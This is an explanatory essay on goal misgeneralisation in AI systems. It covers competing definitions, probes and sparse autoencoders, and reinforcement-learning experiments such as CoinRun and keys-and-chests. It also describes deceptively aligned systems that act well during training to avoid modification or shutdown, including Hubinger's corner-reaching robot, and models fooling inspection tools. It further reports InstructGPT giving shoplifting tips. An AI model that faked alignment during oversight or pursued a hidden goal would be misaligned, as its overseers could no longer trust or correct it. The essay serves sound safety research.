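# Goal misgeneralisation under distribution shift as a reason to inspect internal representations

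## The argument and the terms it uses

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained AI system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the feedback it got in training was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange the social life of a user called Alice. The developers want it to book whatever Alice prefers, but because she usually meets her friends for dinner, it learns to book restaurants. When the pandemic comes, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant may know that she would rather stay at home, but it still uses its skill at finding tables and persuading people to get her into a restaurant. In the paper's example dialogue, it tells her that vaccinated people can't get COVID.

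The booking assistant illustrates most of the terms. Training means adjusting a system's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it scores better on examples. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for what the system does. Suppose the assistant's reward is Alice's approval of each booking. That reward is correct, since nobody rewarded restaurants as such. The intended goal is to book what Alice prefers. The learned goal is whichever goal best accounts for what the system does across conditions, including new ones, and here that is to book restaurants. Calling it a goal doesn't imply that it is explicitly represented inside the assistant. "Restaurant" is a proxy, a feature that matches the intended goal in training but may not match it later. The pandemic brings a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets later. Situations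 outside the training range are "out of distribution".

Alice's request for a video call is a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy lead to different actions. The term is adapted from "distinguishing levels" in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a paper on training agents to avoid this failure. Developers could stage such a request before release, if it occurred to them, but many other conditions also stay constant during training. Besides the absence of a pandemic, Shah and colleagues list the absence of a major world war, cheap clean water in developed countries, and ordinary computers not having been replaced by quantum ones. A learned goal may depend on any of these, and no team can write a test for each. The proposal is therefore to inspect the system's internal representations as well as test its behaviour.

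### Looking inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, arranged in layers. The calculations use weights that stay the same from one input to the next, and their intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input. An internal representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something, such as the position of an object. The pattern is seldom confined to a single activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, so investigators usually look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations. Internal inspection means examining weights or activations to learn what a network computes and why it acts as it does. A behavioural test examines only what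 the system does or says for given inputs.

A probe is a small classifier that people train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a simple example, in which someone has a model that translates between English and French and wants to find out whether its first hidden layer contains information about which of the two languages a sentence is in. They can't tell by looking at the activations, so they run many sentences through the model, record the layer's activations for each, label each sentence English or French, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds up the results and predicts "French" if the total passes a threshold. If it predicts well on sentences it did not train on, the layer carries the information. A flexible enough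 probe can also succeed by exploiting noise, so careful investigators train a second probe on random labels and check how much better the real one does. Someone has to choose the property before training a probe, so probes only test for properties that people have already thought of.

With a sparse autoencoder the choice comes afterwards. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large stock of parts, called features, while using only a few at once. If x stands for the activations, the autoencoder approximates them as

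x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is the fixed direction belonging to one feature, and each f (zero or positive) is that feature's strength on the present input. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, and the penalty drives most strengths to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production language model of the company Anthropic, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word). People then interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, and in this way the team found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The breakdown was incomplete. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations,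 and roughly 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never came on in a sample of ten million tokens. Two years later Barez and colleagues still caution that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part.

In an intervention, investigators change a network's activations to test whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, raised one activation out of 32,768, and the agent often headed for the matching part of the maze. Investigators can also remove the component of the activations that lies along a direction found by a probe, then check whether the network gets worse at its task. If it does, that is evidence that the network was using the information, but if it doesn't, the result is inconclusive because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

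The rest of the argument depends heavily on the difference between information that is present in a network and information that the network uses. A probe tests whether information is present. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined models that judge how one sentence relates to another, and found that probes could reliably recover a linguistic property, such as the tense of the main verb, even when the models could not use it for their task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but those activations had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the corresponding activations did influence the answer, but a probe could barely read the count from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026)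 reports that, for a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model, the features most closely aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

A probe would very likely find "this place is a restaurant" in the scheduling assistant's activations, but it would find the same thing in an assistant that had learned the intended goal, since that assistant also has to know what kind of place it is booking. Telling the two apart would take evidence that the assistant chooses a place because it is a restaurant, even when Alice wants something else. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about their own findings on deception, noting that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

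### The five premises

Shah and colleagues model training as scoring a system only on its outputs. They suggest that tools revealing the computation behind those outputs could let developers select models that produce good outputs "for good reasons", but add that this selection may favour a model that deceives the tools too. Mini and colleagues argue that behaviour can mislead because a model may look aligned with human goals and then competently pursue other goals in deployment (real use). They study a network's internal goals, hoping to better predict what it will do in unfamiliar settings. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that two models with identical behaviour may compute in radically different ways, and that only looking inside can distinguish them before one fails.

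Spelled out, the argument that developers should inspect a system before deploying it has five premises.

1. Training sometimes yields competent systems with the wrong goal.
2. Behavioural tests before deployment can leave open which goal a system learned.
3. The difference between having the intended goal and having the wrong one already exists inside the system before the shift.
4. Investigators can find that difference without knowing beforehand what to look for.
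5. What they find still holds after the shift, and comes in time to change a decision.

The conclusion depends on all of them. If training reliably produced the intended goal, inspection would cost money and find nothing. If tests always exposed a wrong goal, developers would run tests instead, which are faster and cheaper. Tests may fail to expose a wrong goal because the training data may fit two goals equally well. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a network's weights that both score well in training but behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random initial values of the weights. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states a general result for training environments that are ambiguous between goals. More tests help only if some of them are distinguishing situations. Shah and colleagues also imagine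 a system that has a different goal from the intended one, can predict that its developers may shut it down for bad behaviour, and therefore acts throughout training exactly as a well-meaning system would.

In one sense, the difference obviously already exists inside the system. Once the weights stop changing, they determine how the network will respond to any input, apart from deliberate randomness, so two assistants that will treat Alice differently in the pandemic must already have different weights. But nobody can act on knowing only that the weights differ. The argument requires a difference that a person could recognise, and the first premise does not supply one, because a system can behave as if it had a goal without representing that goal internally. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) offers some encouragement, because in small networks trained to classify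 strings of parentheses, the internal representations of familiar inputs predicted how the networks would treat unfamiliar ones. And if a system keeps learning after release, even the weights may not yet differ when it is inspected. The assistant might acquire its preference for restaurants later, from its first thousand users.

The argument depends on the fourth premise more than its wording suggests. If inspectors can find the restaurant goal only after someone suspects it, that person could usually have written a test in which Alice asks for a video call and had the answer the same day. Inspection still has an advantage when no one can stage a situation that would distinguish the goals, for example because it is too dangerous or because the system can tell tests from real use. Otherwise, its special value is in finding proxies that nobody thought of, which investigators can do only if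 they can search without already suspecting a particular proxy.

As for the last premise, inspectors can only study the network on the inputs they have. A feature that tracks Alice's preferences on every request from 2019 might track something else in 2020. Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", and they accept that this requires the analysis to hold out of distribution. The finding also has to reach someone who can still delay the release or retrain the system. Monitoring during deployment, which Shah and colleagues also recommend, is an alternative to inspection. Learning of the problem a month earlier is worth a lot if nobody can undo the failure, but little if the first unwanted restaurant booking does little harm and gets noticed at once.

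A more modest conclusion is that inspection is worth adding to behavioural tests. This is roughly the position of Barez and colleagues, who want inspection to complement less demanding methods because it takes computing power and much of researchers' time. The modest conclusion needs the first three premises as much as the ambitious one does, but it can rely on weaker versions of the other two. Inspectors may start from a suspicion, or find only a vague lead, such as a sign that something about restaurants has an odd influence on the assistant's choices. The testers can then write the video-call test that they had not thought of. If the lead is false, or holds only for familiar requests, they will learn this from the test and will have lost some time. Inspection has to be worth the effort on average, but it does not have to work every time.

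A developer who releases a system because inspectors found nothing wrong is treating that result as evidence that the system has no wrong goal. It is good evidence only if the inspection would probably have found a wrong goal that nobody had thought of, and if what the inspectors saw on familiar inputs still describes the system when the inputs change.

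## What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Researchers need a criterion for telling a competent system with the wrong goal from one that has broken down before they can check the first premise against evidence. Two groups published such criteria in 2022. Langosco, Koch and colleagues took the name "goal misgeneralisation" from Shah and colleagues, after using "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Although the two groups use the same name, their definitions classify some cases differently.

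### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for reinforcement learning, where training uses a reward function that assigns a number to each move from one state to another. A system's goal has misgeneralised if, after a distribution shift, the system still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward function, and so earns little reward under the original one.

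The test used to make "appears to" precise comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain a system either mechanically or by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Formally, a device is a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is a system described by the function it optimises. Since one system can fit both descriptions, the test compares how well each explains what the system did.

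Let τ be a trajectory, the record of states and actions in one run. The two explanations give it these probabilities:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over the candidate reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over the candidate devices d

Each sum is a mixture, meaning that it averages over many possible explanations. The investigator fixes the prior weights P(R) and P(d) before seeing the trajectory. A device d is a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions), so P(τ | d) is the probability that following it would produce τ. Calculating P(τ | R) requires a model of how something pursuing R would act. In one popular model, a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward.

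A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and if P(τ | agent) is greater than P(τ | device) on average over the trajectories τ it produces there. These trajectories also indicate which goal R the policy is pursuing, since the probability of R given τ is proportional to P(τ | R) · P(R).

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They scripted the trajectories instead of training a network, so that the right answers were known in advance. In training, the goal sits on a fixed square. When the goal moves, the misgeneralising policy still takes the shortest path to the old square, while the robust policy takes the shortest path to the new one. The incapable policy has memorised a single route from one starting point. When it starts elsewhere, it moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses that route, which it then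 follows.

The agent mixture's candidate goals were every accessible square and the intended goal, wherever it currently was, all weighted equally. In the model, a goal-pursuing agent took a best step except when it made an error, and the model averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1. The devices could react only to the type of the next cell (empty, wall, start or goal) in the direction of their last move. In the second and third columns of the results below, lower numbers mean a better explanation.

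| Policy | −log P(τ) under agents | −log P(τ) under devices | Probability of agent | Reaches the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 | Yes |
| Misgeneralising | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 | Only by accident |
| Incapable | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 | Only if it crosses its old route |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 | Yes |

The fourth column follows from the two before it. If agents and devices start out equally likely, and a and b are the negative natural logarithms for agents and devices, Bayes' rule gives

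P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b))

For the misgeneralising policy, a − b is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9, so the trajectory is about 8 million times as probable under the agent mixture. For the incapable policy, the difference is +3, so the trajectory is about 20 times as probable under the devices, and the probability of an agent is 0.047. The published 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, so rounding in the 72 and the 69 could explain the mismatch. The 69 is about what random movement would give, since fifty random choices among four directions have a probability of (1/4)⁵⁰, whose negative logarithm is 69.3. The devices therefore explain this policy about as well as random movement does, and the goals explain it slightly worse.

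The definition also needs to require low reward. The robust policy's difference is −20, which favours an agent by nearly 500 million to one. Without the reward condition, the test would count this policy as goal misgeneralisation even though it does exactly what its designers want, and with more confidence than the policy that goes to the wrong square. Low reward alone would not be enough, because the incapable policy would then count too.

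The trajectories in this example were scripted, so it shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but not how often trained networks fail in this way. The definition is difficult to apply to anything much larger. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard, that the computation soon becomes intractable, and that systems made of several agents do not fit naturally. The result also depends on the priors. Orseau and colleagues describe one choice under which almost everything may look like an agent, because it penalises devices for computation time but does not penalise agents for planning. They call their definition of agency relative because two observers with different priors can watch the same run and reach different conclusions.

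### Able to pursue the intended goal

Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system and rests on two others. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if people can tune it to do the task well there much more quickly than they could teach it from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training briefly on a few examples. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with a different one.

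They illustrate this with a second imaginary assistant, which books Alice's flights. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night, then books the flight with the highest score. Alice's preferences correspond to the weights −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant looks for weights that reproduce her past choices. In those examples she always picked a non-stop flight over flights with a stop, and the weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce her choices equally well. With these weights the assistant favours expensive night flights, and from the next list it books the worst one for her. It is still capable of the intended goal, because someone could change the three weights to match Alice's. It would not be capable of minimising daytime flights, for example, since it has no feature that counts them.

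The capability requirement is the main difference between the two 2022 definitions. Suppose the goal in the gridworld moved across a river, and the policy, which had never learned to swim, went efficiently to the old square. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralisation, because reward is low and the behaviour is clearly goal-directed. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure unless the policy could quickly learn to swim. They think their definition more precisely identifies the situations that worry them. A developer deciding on a release may care less about the difference, since a system that heads competently for the wrong place can do harm whether or not it could have reached the right one. Shah and colleagues' definition is easier to apply in practice, because people can try tuning a language model, whereas nobody can compute the two mixtures for one.

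*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published in June 2026, adds a third definition. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* models the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for facts, decisions and utilities and whose arrows show which of them depend on which. A distribution shift replaces the probabilities of some of the variables. An agent is a function that assigns a policy to each possible distribution, and it is robustly capable, for a given utility function, if every policy it assigns is optimal. Let U be the training objective. An agent misgeneralises its goal on a set of new distributions if

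1. it is robustly capable with respect to U on all the training distributions, and
2. on the new distributions it is robustly capable with respect to some other utility function, but its policies are very suboptimal for U.

"Very suboptimal" means the expected value of U is far below the best achievable, with no fixed threshold. This definition is precise enough to support theorems, including the ambiguity result mentioned earlier, but it requires optimal behaviour both before and after the shift. A trained network that sometimes bumped into a wall would fail the first condition, even if it was obviously pursuing the wrong goal.

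All three definitions need some way to exclude empty goals. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that even a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The mixtures exclude empty goals through the choice of candidates and priors. In the gridworld, for example, only destinations could be goals. Shah and colleagues require their examples to involve a non-trivial task on which the model does nearly as well as possible, but leave "non-trivial" to judgement. The causal definition, as written, does not exclude empty goals. Every policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns the same value to every outcome, so an agent that behaved incoherently after the shift would satisfy the second condition. The definition would need to restrict which utility functions can count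 as the other goal.

### Related failures

In a capability failure, like that of the incapable policy, the system no longer does anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues consider this less dangerous than goal misgeneralisation, because an incompetent system can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

A misspecified reward can produce the same behaviour as goal misgeneralisation, but the cause is different. Suppose the developers of the scheduling assistant had rewarded it for each restaurant booking instead of for Alice's approval. It would still push her towards restaurants during the pandemic, but because the reward was wrong. Researchers often call a gap between the reward and what the designers want an outer alignment problem, and a gap between the reward and what the system pursues an inner alignment problem. Langosco and colleagues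 distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralisation by scoring the new behaviour with the training reward. The assistant rewarded for bookings would still score well, while the one trained on Alice's approval would score badly. This test works only where the reward is defined for the new situation. That is true of a reward function written into a game, but human ratings exist only for the answers that people rated.

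Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so the optimiser in that case was the cap's designer. If training produces a network that runs such a search, they call the network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which is what the system appears to optimise, judging by its behaviour. In their example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red may learn to go to doors or to go to red things. Testing it in mazes with blue doors would show which it had learned.

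A mesa-optimiser that learned to go to red things would be misgeneralising, but a mesa-optimiser can also have the right objective. Shah and colleagues therefore simplify slightly when they describe mesa-optimisation as a type of goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues treat mesa-optimisation and goal misgeneralisation as distinct. A system can misgeneralise its goal without any internal search, and an optimiser with the correct objective can pursue it in unwanted ways, as when a prediction system makes its own predictions come true.

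Deceptive alignment requires still more. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for a mesa-optimiser that pursues the training objective only to avoid modification. They propose three necessary conditions: its own objective extends beyond the next update of its weights, it has some model of the objective that training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. In their toy example, a robot on a three-by-three grid has five episodes. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can change that objective only after episodes one and two. If the robot goes to B immediately, training replaces its objective and it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three.

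The scheduling assistant doesn't need such reasoning, since booking restaurants was its goal throughout training. A deceptive system has to model the difference between its goal and the intended one, and its own belief that training is over may be the only shift needed to change its behaviour. If it then pursues its own goal competently, that would normally meet both 2022 definitions of goal misgeneralisation. But Langosco and colleagues note that a learned optimiser may also deceive under training conditions, where their definition does not apply. The distinction matters to inspectors because a deceptive system must contain at least a model of the training objective, which they can look for, while a system with ordinary goal misgeneralisation need not contain one.

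### Three hard cases

Shah and colleagues built a small world in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The chance of a new tree appearing at each step is about 0.29 when nine of the maximum ten trees remain, 0.09 when one remains, and one in a million when none does. The agent learned continually, without resets or a separate test phase. At first it moved at random and chopped so rarely that the number of trees usually stayed at the maximum. As it improved, it destroyed every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world, then earned almost no reward for a long period. Eventually it learned to chop no more than a random policy would when six or fewer trees remained, and the trees recovered.

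The agent became skilled enough at chopping trees to bring about situations with few trees, which it had rarely met before, without anyone changing the environment. Shah and colleagues fit the case to their definition by treating everything the agent had experienced up to a given moment as its training data. Until the collapse, chopping faster had always earned more reward, so its experience was consistent with a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. The causal definition excludes the case because the agent was still learning and its policy was not yet optimal for the training objective.

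Behaviour alone also cannot show whether the agent in this case had the wrong goal. An agent with the right goal, collecting as much wood as possible in the long run, would also have cleared the grid if it had not learned how slowly sparse trees regrow. Hubinger and colleagues describe the reverse, a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and which cleans well until it learns that the dirt it removes is not destroyed. The capability condition is meant to separate ignorance from a wrong goal by testing whether brief tuning would have taught the tree-chopper restraint. The agent's slow recovery does not settle this, because with hardly any trees standing it had little to learn from.

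The second case comes from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Shah and colleagues prompted it with ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before answering. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, however, it output "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied with 6, although the prompt had stated that the computer gives the value when it knows all the variables.

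Here "training" means only the examples in the prompt, since nobody adjusted the model's weights for the task. All ten examples were correct, and the model could evidently add. Its success with one and three unknowns rules out the goal of asking exactly two questions, leaving roughly "ask at least once, then answer". The case therefore meets the definition that Shah and colleagues use, but calling this a goal adds little because "first ask, then answer" is just as simple when read as a rule from inputs to outputs, as with the thermostat. A comparison of agents and devices could classify Gopher as either, depending on the priors.

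Shah and colleagues leave open whether goal misgeneralisation explains a harmful answer from InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed tips, such as choosing less closely watched parts of the shop and switching bar codes. GPT-3, the model without that fine-tuning, only continued with more questions of the same sort. Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. If so, this is goal misgeneralisation. But the people rating answers during training were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and they may have preferred answers like this one. In that case the feedback was wrong and the model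 learned what it rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such questions were quite noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not.

Further tests of the model would not settle this, because the two diagnoses differ only in what happened during training. The developers would need to examine the ratings, and noisy ratings might count as neither correct nor incorrect. The diagnosis matters for the repair, since developers would correct bad feedback by giving the raters new instructions, but would fill in missing feedback by adding more harmful questions to the training data. It matters less when deciding whether to release the model, which has the same unwanted tendency either way. An inspection that detected the tendency would be useful even if nobody could say whether it was goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense.

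### Nothing inside is required

Both 2022 definitions are behavioural. The definition from Langosco and colleagues requires only trajectories and a reward. The one from Shah and colleagues requires knowing how well the model performs before and after tuning, and they state that the model need not have an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it. The causal definition is also behavioural, since it treats an agent as a function from distributions to policies, whatever mechanism produces those policies.

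Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to show how little the word "agent" then implies. Its policy network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. The network is therefore much easier to describe as an agent, although it only reacts to the position on the board. The short description would fit just as well even if nothing in the network represented winning.

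A system can misgeneralise whether or not it contains a wrong goal that someone could find. The flight assistant stores its goal as three numbers, and an inspector who read them could see that it favours high prices before it booked any flights. A game-playing network might instead have learned to press "right" on nearly every screen. It would run past a coin in the middle of the level and on to the end, as the agent in Langosco and colleagues' coin experiment did, but it would have no stored destination for an inspector to find.

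Examples of goal misgeneralisation therefore support the first premise but not the third, which requires a recognisable difference inside the system before the shift. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. If trained networks were mesa-optimisers, the third premise would be much easier to defend, because each network would contain an explicit objective. But Hubinger and colleagues argue only that training might produce such networks. They also assume that internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

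## Wrong goals in agents trained by reinforcement learning

Video games are useful for studying wrong goals because researchers write the reward function and so know exactly what the intended goal is, whereas with InstructGPT they have to guess what the raters preferred. When an agent scores well in training but badly in altered levels, a recording of its play usually shows whether it lost its skill or kept it and pursued the wrong goal.

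### Coins, corners and walls

Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations in 2022. They adapted games from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates new levels, so that agents can't succeed by memorising sequences of moves. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and, by default, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places that the character could reach, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level as competently as before.

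Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and averaged the results over ten random seeds (a seed fixes the chance elements of a training run). Their agents also typically ran past the coin, and they earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. Most of the coins they collected were therefore ones they happened to hit on the way.

Agents can reach the coin by accident, so raw scores can misleadingly suggest that they pursue it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent that reached the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down reached it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference plausibly comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent jumped up and down at the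 right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. They then retrained the agent with a proprietary method from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, which used one human choice between two candidate goals. The retrained agent reached the coin in 71.70% of levels, so the original agent had been leaving behind coins that it could have collected.

An agent that runs past the coin could be trying to move right or to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right, even though the network's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall.

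They also trained agents on mixtures of levels. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the failure became much rarer, and raising that share reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make agents go for the coin wherever it was. This fix is easy for someone who knows that the coin's position is the problem. The original 100,000 levels varied in many other ways, but that variety did not prevent the failure.

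Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, using a larger region in each experiment. These agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese. Developers therefore can't assume that a few exceptions in the training data will always stop an agent from relying on a proxy such as location.

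### Colour or shape

In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line at a random position, so no place or direction could serve as a proxy. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the line blocked the way to the gem. The training reward was correct for either goal, so this is goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

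The 102 trials measure a trained agent's habit fairly precisely, but they are a weaker guide to what the next training run would produce. Langosco and colleagues reported that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference for colour, but found that changing the seed could switch it to shape. It traced the preference to an arbitrary choice, made during learning, of which colour channel (red, green or blue) the agent uses to detect its target. A screen produces yellow by combining red and green, so an agent that relied on the green channel would detect a yellow gem and might barely register a red line. It would seem to prefer yellow, although it had only learned to respond to the green channel.

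### Keys and shields

An agent can also learn to treat collecting a useful object as the goal. In the Keys and Chests game, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where almost any key was worth having. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had.

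They suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because it finds keys more often than it opens chests, which makes finding keys easier to learn from. More generally, they expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback.

Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure by testing agents on longer episodes than they were trained on. Their 14-by-14 gridworld starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. Collecting an apple earns 1 point and colliding with a monster loses 1, but if the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is to focus on shields until the monsters are gone, then on apples. One group of agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which some monsters almost always survived to the end. In tests lasting 200 steps, these agents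 often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples than they could have.

Like the tree-chopping agent, these agents caused the distribution shift themselves by doing well. Their training data also contained enough information to distinguish the goals, since apples had earned points and shields never had. But always preferring shields worked well enough in 25-step episodes that training did little to correct it. The agents still collected some apples, though fewer than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

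### A failure that nobody designed

One objection is that researchers built these games to produce the failure, for example by fixing the coin at the end of the level and then moving it. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, and that such examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice.

They present one reinforcement-learning case as found "in the wild". Another research team had trained an agent to learn from others in a simulated 3D world with obstacles. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. In some training episodes, a partner bot visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after it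 had gone.

When Shah and colleagues replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent kept following it and accumulated penalties, scoring far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the problem and look for the right order itself. It accumulated the penalties because it was still competent at following. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, and an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero.

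This case answers part of the objection, because nobody had designed the training to produce a follower with the wrong goal. But somebody still had to think of the anti-expert, which is about the worst partner the agent could meet. The agent was also trained to predict its partner's position, which never rewarded following but may have encouraged it to pay attention to the partner. The example shows that an ordinary research project can produce a wrong goal by accident, but not how often this happens.

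### Preferences after two rounds of training

In May 2026, Brown and Young reported a more systematic experiment in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on every combination in a planned set and recorded what each one did, rather than looking for a striking failure. They were particularly interested in agents trained on one goal after another, because developers also train frontier AI models in several stages.

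Each agent moved through randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes and, in training, earned reward for reaching one particular object, such as a red cross. There were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red and black objects for another 3 million steps. They left out blue in the second stage because the network receives red and blue in equivalent ways, so the results would have mirrored those for red. This produced 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two.

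For the tests, they added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent in 100 mazes for every pair and counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. They defined an agent's preference as these frequencies.

To summarise the preferences, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system that chess players use for ratings. Each object A gets a rating V for a given agent, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

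P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If object A's rating is 400 points higher than another object's, the agent chooses A ten times out of eleven. The researchers also included "neither object" as an option with a rating of zero, so the agent tends to leave objects with negative ratings alone. Most objects had negative ratings, though agents trained on more colours and shapes pursued more of the objects.

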